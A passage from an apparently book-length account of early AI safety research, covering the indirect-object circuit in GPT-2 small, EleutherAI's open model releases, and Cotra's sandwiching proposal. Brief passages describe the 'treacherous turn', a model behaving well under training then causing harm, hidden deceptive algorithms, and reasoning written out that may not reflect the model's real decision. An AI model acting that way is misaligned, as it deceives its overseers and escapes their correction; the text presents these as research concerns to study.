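| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Look back at the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
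| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Use the previous token heads' record to send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | The final "to" | Pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Look at "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Look at "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

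GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" by detecting that "John" is repeated and excluding it, and nothing in this list determines who received the drink.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or by passing on its position. To compare the two, the team took the outputs of these heads from altered sentences, in which they had replaced the names or exchanged their positions, and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. A simple sum fitted the results well:

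logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 when the position signal is unchanged and −1 when it points to the other name's position. T is 1 when the signal about the name's identity is unchanged, 0 when it refers to an unrelated name, and −1 when it refers to the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. GPT-2 small then favored "John" about as strongly as it normally favors "Mary". Position had more than twice the effect of identity. The information passed between the heads is mostly about position in the sentence, which the team had not expected.

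### Path patching

The logit lens gives a quick first idea of where to look. TransformerLens' demo applied it to eight IOI prompts, and the logit difference showed that GPT-2 small couldn't do the task at all before layer 7. Nearly all the improvement came from the attention heads in layer 9, and the heads in layers 10 and 11 made the result slightly worse.

These readings show which parts of the model write the answer, but not which earlier parts they depend on. Activation patching, described in the previous section, can find those earlier parts, but it doesn't distinguish the paths by which they affect the answer. If changing a head in layer 3 alters the answer, the head may have affected the output directly or through one or more later heads.

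The Redwood team therefore developed path patching, which generalises an earlier method called causal mediation analysis. It measures the effect of a sending head on a chosen receiver, such as the query of a later head, while blocking every route through other heads. Each test uses an IOI sentence and a copy in which three unrelated names replace the original ones, so that no name is repeated. For example, the copy might begin with Alice and Tom and then have Sarah give the drink. The steps are:

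1. Run GPT-2 on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the IOI sentence again. Hold every head at its saved IOI output, except the sending head, which gets its output from the copy.
3. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver and let everything after it compute normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

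A large drop means that the sending head passes something important directly to that receiver. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Steps 2 and 4 each need a new run for every pair, so testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes over 57,000 runs. That is manageable with GPT-2 small, but it helps explain why the team cared about how much compute the method needed.

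The team started from the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raised the logit difference, which they called name movers, and two others that lowered it, which they called negative name movers. Next they looked for what affected the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. They traced the information that the S-inhibition heads carry back to the duplicate token and induction heads, and then one step further to the previous token heads.

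Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the team also calculated what each of the three name movers would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three, that name was among the five tokens the output favoured most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which is strong evidence that name movers copy names.

The team had weaker evidence about the duplicate token and induction heads, which it said it had lacked time to check as thoroughly. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences. When "A B" is followed by another "A", they help predict "B". In IOI the same heads help mark a name as repeated, but the team did not work out how. It guessed that the GPT-2 heads that make the right answer less likely might limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

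### Tests the circuit passed and failed

The explanation of the 26 heads could still be wrong, so the team tested whether those heads could do the task without the other 118. Switching a head off by setting its output to zero gave noisy results, probably because later parts of the model rely on its usual average. The team instead replaced the output with that average, which removes whatever varies from sentence to sentence and keeps whatever stays the same.

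The results depended heavily on which sentences the team averaged over. At first they used IOI sentences, and switching off the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do little. But every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that some name was repeated. The team then averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repetition. They also took a separate average for each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

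F is the mean logit difference, M is the full model, and C is the circuit, which is GPT-2 with every head outside the 26 switched off.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model. The full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the difference. The odds favoring the right name were about 35 to 1 for the full model and about 22 to 1 for the circuit.

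That is a good score, but the test is too easy, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1. F is also an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% across sentences. The team couldn't explain this variation, but suspected that GPT-2 uses slightly different circuits for different templates.

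The backup heads were the clearest evidence that faithfulness isn't enough. Switching off all three name movers should have crippled the model, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their behavior and supplied the answer. The team labelled the eight most influential of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others behave differently, for example by copying both names equally. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. An informal follow-up found that GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout, also compensated, but less strongly.

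Backups make it harder to use ablation to identify which parts of a model matter. Removing an important part may change little because another part takes over its function, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the removed part was irrelevant.

**Completeness** is meant to catch missing parts. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every possible set K of heads from the circuit, this gap should be small:

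| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

The simpler circuit can't do the task once it loses its name movers, while the full model switches to its backups. The 26-head circuit did well when the team removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. But 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to check, so the team also searched for bad cases with a program that repeatedly picked ten remaining heads at random and removed whichever one most widened the gap between the circuit and the full model. It found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and on this search the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the simpler one.

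The circuit clearly fails here. Under some combinations of damage, it behaves almost as differently from GPT-2 small as it could, so it must leave out something that the model can use. The sets of damaged heads gave little indication of what was missing. One set, for example, combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. For each head, the team looked for a situation in which adding it back made a difference, and they found an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for every one. The circuit therefore passed, although several of its heads matter very little. Adding back one S-inhibition head when the other three were missing raised the logit difference from 0.24 to 0.92, while adding back one of the backup heads raised it only from 0.41 to 0.45.

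None of these tests removed the MLP layers, which C keeps in full. Switching off any single MLP after the first had little effect, but switching off all the later ones together brought the logit difference to −1.1, so GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability. The 26 heads account for how information about the names moves through the sentence, but they can't do the task without the MLPs. *Interpretability in the Wild* left the MLPs' role to later work.

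Researchers have since developed stricter tests, including causal scrubbing, which Redwood developed and came to prefer. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that the method replaces a model's internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis being tested treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour shouldn't change. In IOI, for example, if a head passes on only the position of a repeated name, its output could be replaced with its output on any other sentence that has the repeat in the same place.

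### Sentences that fool the model

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something new. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by eliminating the repeated one, then repeating both names should confuse it. The Redwood team tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the second name without changing the answer. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, "Mary had a good day", and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. A person would still say that he gave it to Mary.

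| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Wrong name ranked above right name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeating the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeating the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The extra sentence raised the rate of wrong names from 0.7% to 23.4% and lowered the average odds in favour of the right name to about 3.4 to 1. The control, in the middle row, adds the same kind of sentence but mentions "John" instead of "Mary". Performance improved slightly there, so the added length wasn't the problem.

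The circuit predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Taken literally, the three-step procedure would remove both names and leave nothing to output. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about three times in four, so it must use some other information as well. The team found that the S-inhibition heads also looked at the second "Mary". Ordinary IOI sentences have no second "Mary", and the team's analysis didn't cover this behavior.

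The practical gain was small too. One member of the team found these sentences after about an hour of thought, but they conceded that people could have found them without the circuit by experimenting for longer. The result shows that the explanation can guide a search for failures, but not that interpretability finds failures ordinary testing would miss, which would matter much more for safety.

### "Streetlight interpretability"

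The Redwood team criticised their own work as "streetlight interpretability", meaning that they had searched where the light was good. They had chosen IOI largely because a short algorithm can solve it, and they expected such behaviours to have cleaner circuits than most. They thought IOI probably gave a misleading picture of how easy interpretability is in general, and of the behaviours people most want to explain. They suspected that most of what language models do comes from huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, spread across many parts of the model.

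Nanda said he had learned a lot from IOI, though he thought it reasonable to object that it was a cherry-picked task on a tiny model. He had learned that models contain backup components and reuse existing ones for new purposes. The difficulties of studying this one circuit had also led researchers to develop path patching, an improvement in their methods. He agreed that the real aim was to study less convenient problems, but advised people to build their skills on tractable ones first.

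This reply is convincing for some claims and not for others. One good example is enough to show that ablation can mislead because of backups, or that the choice of sentences to average over can hide a head's role. Both problems matter to anyone studying a larger model, and a team working on a much slower model might have taken far longer to find them. Redundancy has remained a concern. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often can't show that a circuit is strictly necessary and sufficient, because many behaviours depend on several overlapping pathways.

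To establish how many behaviours have a circuit that people can understand, researchers would need to study a sample of behaviours chosen for some reason other than convenience, and report the failures as well as the successes. A single chosen example isn't enough. The field has been slow to produce such a sample. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed cherry-picking among its problems, noting that researchers often present carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results.

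The same gap limits what IOI can show about safety. A partly explained circuit in GPT-2 small is the expected result whether these methods will eventually detect deception in a far more capable model or work only on easy problems. Finding more circuits of the same kind would do little to show which is true, because in either case researchers would keep succeeding on tasks they picked for being easy.

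## The view that safety research needed larger open models

EleutherAI thought GPT-2 was too small for some of the most important safety research. The group began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's service. Connor Leahy, one of its three founders, had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before. He later recalled that some people in alignment had asked why he didn't just use GPT-2, since it probably had the same properties, and had challenged him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He thought he could, but that the question missed the point. He expected to learn most by building large models and studying them closely, without knowing in advance what he would find.

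### The argument for releasing a large model

EleutherAI published its reasons in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer with the same basic design as GPT-2 and GPT-3. If so, researchers could study weaker models with that design before anyone built the dangerous system. Interpretability researchers would need the weights, because methods such as activation patching change values inside the model.

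The case for a larger model depended on the claim that some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models. EleutherAI's example was few-shot learning, in which a model does a task better after seeing a few worked examples in its input. Later results in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model of the period, help test this claim. The table shows how often several models added two-digit numbers correctly without any examples. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are estimates.

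| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350M | 0.6% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3B | 0.9% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7B | 2.5% |
| GPT-J | 6B | 23.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20B | 57.0% |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 175B | 76.9% |

Within the GPT-3 family, the ability to add is almost absent up to 6.7 billion parameters and strong at 175 billion. Someone studying how language models add would therefore have found little to examine in a GPT-3 model the size of GPT-2. But GPT-J did almost ten times as well as Curie, a GPT-3 model of about the same size, and Black and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-J's training data included equations.

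Few-shot learning also depended on more than model size. Five examples raised GPT-J's scores by about 5 percentage points, but they raised the scores of Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model, which was more than twice as large, by less than 2. EleutherAI was right that small models lack some abilities, but larger models don't automatically have them.

EleutherAI was also confident that models of GPT-3's scale were "not world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 had existed for about a year without any catastrophe. It saw a chance to do safety research before more dangerous models arrived. The year without a catastrophe is good evidence that a copy of GPT-3 would not take over the world by itself, but it is weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3 and cut them off, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

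EleutherAI also argued that withholding a copy of GPT-3 would prevent little harm. It held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that simply making a transformer larger worked, which any well-funded organisation could then do. The post listed six other large models, from companies and institutes in the United States, South Korea and China, and cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over replications was about six months at best.

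The 99% figure was a guess, and EleutherAI gave no calculation for it. Its claim was better supported for rich organisations than for everyone else. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its volunteers never built one of GPT-3's size. GPT-J had about one twenty-ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, and GPT-NeoX-20B had about one ninth. Outsiders couldn't freely download a model as large as GPT-3 until BigScience released BLOOM, just over two years after the GPT-3 paper.

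EleutherAI did not extend this argument to models of every size. It said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI did not give a cutoff between the two in that post. Leahy later gave a more practical rule: EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art. So the case for openness applied to models that trailed the leading companies' best models, and it would have to be made again for each release.

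### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size relative to the largest GPT-2 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.8 and 1.7 times | MIT |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6B | 4 times | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20B | 13 times | Apache 2.0 |

Both licences let anyone use, alter and sell the models with few conditions. In *EleutherAI*, an account of the group by its members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) said that each release was the largest publicly available English next-word model at the time. They excluded an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM from this comparison because it performed worse than much smaller models.

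In its first-year retrospective, EleutherAI described its first release, the GPT-Neo models, as proofs of concept that had sat in storage for months. It was surprised when people cared about them. GPT-J followed within three months and performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

EleutherAI trained all of these models on the Pile, a collection of over 825 gigabytes of text that it had assembled from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents, film subtitles and the emails of the energy company Enron. The Pile is about twenty times the size of WebText. It was also public, so researchers could investigate whether a model had worked something out or had seen it in training. Black and colleagues mention one such study, which found that GPT-J was more accurate on a sum when the equation appeared more often in the Pile. Outsiders couldn't run that test on any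 size of GPT-2 because WebText wasn't public.

Researchers could also study how GPT-NeoX-20B developed during training, because Black and colleagues offered checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps of its 150,000-step training run. That would be about 150 checkpoints, compared with none for GPT-2.

Their paper gives the fullest version of the alignment rationale. They wrote that the model "is not the system we need to align", but that experiments on it might produce results that carried over to later models. They hoped interpretability would reveal deceptive algorithms inside a model before these caused real-world failures. They also suggested using a language model's knowledge of human values as part of the reward signal for training other systems, or getting a model to write out its reasoning so that people could check it. They warned that the written reasoning might have little to do with how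 the model reached its decision.

Other proposals were to study the goal-directed characters that a language model can simulate and to use models as assistants in alignment research. GPT-2 was a reasonable subject for the interpretability work, as the Mary and John circuit shows, but it was poorly suited to most of the other proposals, which need a model that can reason in several steps or represent what people value. The strength of EleutherAI's case therefore depends on the kind of safety research.

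GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest open model for about three months. In May 2022 Meta began releasing OPT, a family of models built to match GPT-3. Anyone could download the versions up to 66 billion parameters, and researchers could apply for access to the 175-billion-parameter version. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was released in July, open to all under a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses. By the end of the year, according to EleutherAI's second retrospective, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two other models as the sixth-largest open model.

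Open models were now as large as GPT-3, so EleutherAI decided it could leave supplying them to others and turn to the research it had wanted them for. In December it released Pythia, a set of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters, designed for studying how models change during training and with size.

### The research that followed

Black and colleagues said the benefits of open models were "not hypothetical" and cited seven papers that earlier releases had made possible. The list is mixed evidence that safety research needed larger models, since it includes the logit lens, which nostalgebraist developed on GPT-2, and a study of offensive material in a dataset of images and captions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also on the list, is a better example.

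*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) presented a method for finding where a model stores a fact and rewriting it. The researchers worked mainly on the 1.5B GPT-2, then tested the method on GPT-J with 2,000 altered facts to check that the result was not peculiar to one model. In October 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* made GPT-J a main subject and extended the approach to thousands of facts at once, in both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Larger models were useful for studying facts because GPT-2 stores fewer of them.

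The study closest to EleutherAI's hopes came out in December. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to write errors that people don't notice, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for what a model represents as true regardless of what it writes. Their method works on yes-or-no questions and uses no correct answers:

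1. Write each question twice, once followed by "yes" (x⁺) and once by "no" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both and save its internal values.
3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and likewise for "no", so that the answer word itself doesn't give the difference away.
4. Train a small classifier, or probe, that turns the saved values into a probability p that the answer is true.

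Training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

Exactly one of the two answers should be true, so their probabilities should sum to one. The first term penalises the probe when they don't. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy that term, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. They stayed accurate when the prompts led a model to give wrong answers. Outside researchers need the weights to use this method because it reads a model's internal values, and they need a model that represents the correct answers internally.

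One problem is that the formula gives the same result if the probe swaps "true" and "false", so researchers need another way to tell which is which. A more serious problem is that any property that reliably differs between the two versions of a question would satisfy the formula, so a probe that scores well on questions with known answers may still not track truth on harder ones. Later researchers continued the approach, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that training without human labels could match or exceed training with them, even for a general-purpose assistant.

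The six models were GPT-J, T5, two models derived from T5, and versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Only GPT-J came from EleutherAI. The study therefore supports the claim that safety research needed capable open models, but it would probably have gone ahead even if EleutherAI had released nothing.

Other uses were smaller. Redwood Research worked with GPT-Neo models, and GPT-Neo served as a comparison for two GPT-2 findings, the backup heads and the logit lens.

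EleutherAI's own interpretability work was slow to appear. In October 2022, more than a year and a half after the first GPT-Neo release, Phang and colleagues described it as "as-of-yet unpublished". Members had started on what became the tuned lens early in 2022, then neglected it until Nora Belrose took it up. By the time of the second retrospective, nobody had seriously requested GPT-NeoX-20B's partly trained checkpoints.

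Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, later said in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, that "hundreds of researchers" had used the three releases. Her figure covers research of every kind. The safety research EleutherAI hoped for had begun by the end of 2022, but there was little of it. More of it used GPT-J than GPT-NeoX-20B, which had the most detailed alignment rationale.

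### Whether open releases sped up AI or helped misuse

The main objection was that anything that helps safety researchers also helps everyone else. Hobbhahn and Räuker discussed this in a 2022 post on whether safety work can justify speeding up AI. Someone explaining EleutherAI's position replied that its models were far behind the best, so they added very little to progress towards human-level AI. They added that there was a significant chance that alignment methods would carry over to such AI only if researchers developed them on large language models. Hobbhahn and Räuker accepted that the models helped safety research but answered that "If an aligned researcher can benefit from access, so could a non-aligned researcher".

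The worry that open models could speed up capabilities research is serious because few AI researchers work on safety. From a keyword search of papers from 2021, Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that only about one AI paper in a hundred concerned safety. If a release helped all researchers equally, nearly all of the help would go to people working on something else. Black and colleagues argued that the help would go mostly to people with less money and equipment, because the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities already had better models. Their argument answers the worry about the leading companies, but not about smaller firms and academics, who could also use an open model to improve AI.

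Training methods can spread along with the weights. InfoQ (2021) reported that GPT-J's new software trained 125% more efficiently than GPT-Neo's. Hobbhahn and Räuker gave more efficient training as an example of how safety research might accidentally speed up AI progress.

In late 2022, after studying nine models similar to GPT-3, Ben Cottier estimated how earlier publication choices had affected two open models.

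| Publication choice | Model | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published GPT-3's training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks saved | 0–6 weeks |
| OpenAI kept GPT-3's training code private | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| OpenAI kept GPT-3's training code private | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| No suitable large dataset, or code to prepare one, was public | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |

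The volunteers lost far more time than Meta did because code was withheld, which fits EleutherAI's view that secrecy does little to stop well-funded groups. Cottier also estimated that publishing all the training settings of a GPT-3-like model saves about 8% of the computing cost of replicating it, or roughly $440,000.

He was 90% confident that open training code released this late would speed up the leading companies' models by a month at most. He thought the release of OPT and BLOOM would bring forward better performance on practical tasks by about two weeks and have little effect on more basic progress. These are one person's judgements, and he described himself as highly uncertain. They still support EleutherAI's side of the argument about acceleration, as long as its models stay well behind the best ones.

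Cottier's work gives EleutherAI's case less support on the benefits. He thought researchers could already do much of their work on model behaviour through services like OpenAI's, without the weights. On that view, open weights are especially useful for interpretability and unrestricted fine-tuning. He expected wide access to OPT and BLOOM to at least double the amount of relevant research, but he did not estimate the value of that research.

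Misuse is a separate question, because a model that is of no use to Google could still help a spammer. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm and could get such models anyway. Black and colleagues added that companies and governments rich enough to train a large model were much more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with one. EleutherAI also compared language models to Photoshop, as the open letter about GPT-2 had, and thought society should study attacks and build defences instead of limiting access.

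This reply is persuasive about state propaganda but much less so about harassment, fraud and spam, where the harm may come from many people who could never train their own model. It depends on harm being as concentrated as EleutherAI's 99% figure implies, and EleutherAI offered no evidence for that figure. EleutherAI now addresses the risk from open weights more directly, and in 2026 its listed projects include safeguards that still work after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model.

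### Conjecture's policy of not publishing by default

In March 2022, a month after the GPT-NeoX-20B release, Leahy and others from EleutherAI launched Conjecture, an alignment company. It would keep its research private by default and decide case by case whether to release a model. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), published in July, set out this approach as written rules. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading, such as an idea that makes AI more capable sooner.

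Readers asked whether the founders had changed their minds. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never favoured publishing everything. He said it had kept at least two advances to itself for a time, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He accepted that the new policy was somewhat different. Conjecture thought that serious alignment research would almost certainly uncover ways to make models more capable, and that a public chat server was a bad place to handle them.

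This was a concession to the critics about research findings, but not about the models EleutherAI had already released. EleutherAI continued to work in the open. Leahy said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, but he didn't think it was, partly because of the fact-editing research that had used it.

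## The view that the main alignment problems appear only in much larger models

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that alignment researchers should practise on models that could already outdo some people at a useful task but weren't doing so. Her example was GPT-3 and health advice. GPT-3's training data included so much medical text that the model could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, so it tended to answer a question about symptoms the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people could get the best advice the model was capable of giving, and how they could tell they had got it when the model had more medical information than they did.

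GPT-2 was a poor subject for this kind of work, because it had little expert knowledge for anyone to draw out.

### The case for practising on GPT-3

Cotra called models like GPT-3 "narrowly superhuman", meaning only that they had the potential to beat some sizeable group of people at a particular task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, contains an example. On 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, where applicants averaged 57%, the model scored 53.7% with no worked examples in the prompt and 65.2% with a few. Whether it beat the average applicant therefore depended on the prompt. With examples, the full model also beat the 13-billion-parameter version by more than 10 points.

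She wanted researchers to choose "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write a program that scores the answers. Go isn't fuzzy, because a program can count wins and losses, and that was enough to train DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to play better than any person. No program can score medical advice this way, and people's ratings of it become unreliable once the model knows more than they do.

Cotra offered some rough tests for whether a project counted. It should fine-tune an existing model without making it larger, require human judgements, and produce something useful. She thought a larger model was more likely to surpass people at something interesting, so she guessed that the starting model should have far more than a billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2.

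She said that such work had only just become possible, and "mostly only in industry AI labs", but she thought a university group that could fine-tune Google's T5 could start straight away.

Her main reason was that people will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and should practice while failures do little harm. Practice would teach researchers practical details, such as how to choose and train the people who rate a model's answers. It would also produce more helpful AI assistants before riskier systems arrived, and might show which long-term alignment proposals work. She thought that experiments in toy games were less likely to carry over to capable systems, and that most interpretability research paid no special attention to models that know more than their users. That criticism applies to the research on the Mary and John circuit, which explains how GPT-2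 does a task any reader can do.

Cotra conceded that her projects weren't designed to catch the failure she found scariest, the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well because it is being trained and causes harm once it is no longer under that control. She hoped milder versions would appear first, in models too weak to do much damage.

### Sandwiching

If a model knows more than anyone available, nobody can check whether a training method has brought out its full ability. Cotra's answer was to pick a task on which the model falls between two groups of people:

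novices < model < experts

She called this "sandwiching". One of her examples was writing short computer functions to solve simple puzzles:

1. Expert programmers fine-tune the model with demonstrations and ratings, which shows how well it can do.
2. People who can't program try to train the model to the same standard.
3. Researchers help them in ways that don't draw on expert knowledge, such as splitting a puzzle into smaller parts or training a model to explain code in plain words.
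4. Researchers compare the two results. If the novices' model is as good as the experts', the help has made up for their lack of expertise.

Experts check the results in a sandwiching experiment, but the method has to work without them, since at some point no expert will know more than the model. Cotra expected that a method that helped novices of different abilities on several tasks would probably keep working after models overtook the best people. Sandwiching can't test this, because it needs someone better than the model.

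GPT-2 would have been hard to sandwich on this task. OpenAI hadn't trained it on code, so it would probably have ranked below the novices. In 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Samuel Bowman tried a simple form of sandwiching with a much larger model, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

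### Replies from Yudkowsky and Hubinger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Evan Hubinger, then a researcher there, commented on a draft of Cotra's argument. Yudkowsky was more favourable than she had expected. He said that if Open Philanthropy turned down a proposal as good as OpenAI's work on summaries, described below, he would look for other funding for it. Both men accepted that GPT-3's unused knowledge was worth working on but disagreed with her about how to do so.

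Yudkowsky thought the central difficulty was that nobody knew what was happening inside GPT-3. Its weights contained medical knowledge, but people could neither find it nor make the model apply it. He had more hope for work that examined the model's internals than for work that rewarded better answers. He expected everyone to die if AI became superhuman while remaining this opaque. He also expected most promising ideas in the field to disappoint, so he advised Cotra to state the problem clearly and leave the solution open. She revised the draft accordingly.

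He was wary of what people might conclude from a successful sandwiching experiment. The method might have worked only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, because the researchers had optimised the model only lightly, or because the model hadn't changed the world it operated in. He wanted researchers who claimed success to list such conditions. This is a serious objection to Cotra's hope that the methods would carry over, though it applies at least as strongly to experiments on GPT-2.

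Hubinger worried that if the result had to be useful, a team trying to make GPT-3 give good medical advice would spend much of its time on problems specific to medicine. He preferred to ask researchers to get honest answers from language models. Cotra replied that this goal would lead people to correct mistakes anyone could notice, while she wanted cases where the model could add to what people knew. Hubinger said he was now more convinced that her idea was good, but he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

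Yudkowsky's preferred version of the project, looking for medical knowledge inside GPT-3, was even harder for outsiders than Cotra's because it required the model's weights, which OpenAI kept private. Burns and colleagues later used GPT-J and T5, whose weights were public, to search for what a model represents as true, though on questions whose answers people already knew.

### What GPT-2 couldn't do

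Cotra's guess about size depends on the evidence that important behaviours need a large model. Between 2020 and 2022, that evidence looked strong for learning from examples and for arithmetic, and weaker for following instructions. Later work has changed that assessment for most of these behaviours.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested the largest GPT-3 on word puzzles that were unlikely to have appeared in its training data. The weights stayed the same, and only the number of worked examples in the prompt changed.

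| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove characters inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble a word, with two letters at each end in place | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Undo a rotation of a word's letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |

Scores with examples generally rose with model size, and larger models gained more from each additional example. GPT-2 had some of this ability. Its induction heads continue patterns from earlier in a text, and Merullo and colleagues gave the 355M model a worked example when they asked it for capital cities. Researchers could use GPT-2 to study simple pattern copying, but not how a model picks up an unfamiliar task like these puzzles.

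The largest GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included examples, while the 13-billion-parameter version got only about half right. The large model hadn't simply memorised the answers, since the GPT-3 team searched the training data for 2,000 of its three-digit addition test problems and found only 17. Many of the model's errors also looked like failed calculations, such as failing to carry a one.

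Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda listed two-digit addition among the open problems in interpretability. He recommended studying it in GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B and warned that smaller models "aren't going to cut it". He put accuracy at about 15% for GPT-J and 50% for GPT-NeoX-20B, somewhat below the figures that Black and colleagues had reported. By either set of figures, GPT-NeoX-20B does well enough to have some mechanism worth finding.

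That was good advice about the models people could download then, but it was soon out of date. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) was able to study addition in Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B using only two examples in each prompt. The researchers had expected a model that adds well to have learned general rules, but they concluded that Gemma-2-2B had not learned them.

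Even GPT-2 can learn to add if it is trained to. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 to split numbers into digits before calculating. The resulting model, Calculon, was very accurate on four- and five-digit sums, where GPT-3 did badly, but it still struggled with multiplication. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that starting from the pretrained GPT-2 helped, as did putting spaces into numbers so that the tokenizer always split them the same way. GPT-2's weakness at addition therefore came partly from its training and from how its numbers were tokenized. These fine-tuned models are less useful for studying how a general language model learns arithmetic without being taught, which was part of what made GPT-3 interesting.

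A model cannot follow an instruction it does not understand. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested understanding by asking models of different sizes in the GPT-3 family for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave almost no probability to the right names. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, so they had learned that the answer was a president but not which one. Only the largest got both right. The probability of the right answer rose smoothly with size, so the improvement was more gradual than the answers alone suggest.

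However, GPT-3 often understood a request and still continued the text in some other way, as in Cotra's health example. OpenAI soon showed that further training could reduce this problem more than making the model larger could.

### Larger models and false answers

Truthfulness was a different case, because larger models did worse. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and tested GPT-2, GPT-3, EleutherAI's models and a version of T5 on them. Lin and Evans were at Oxford and used GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, so outsiders could do this work without GPT-3's weights.

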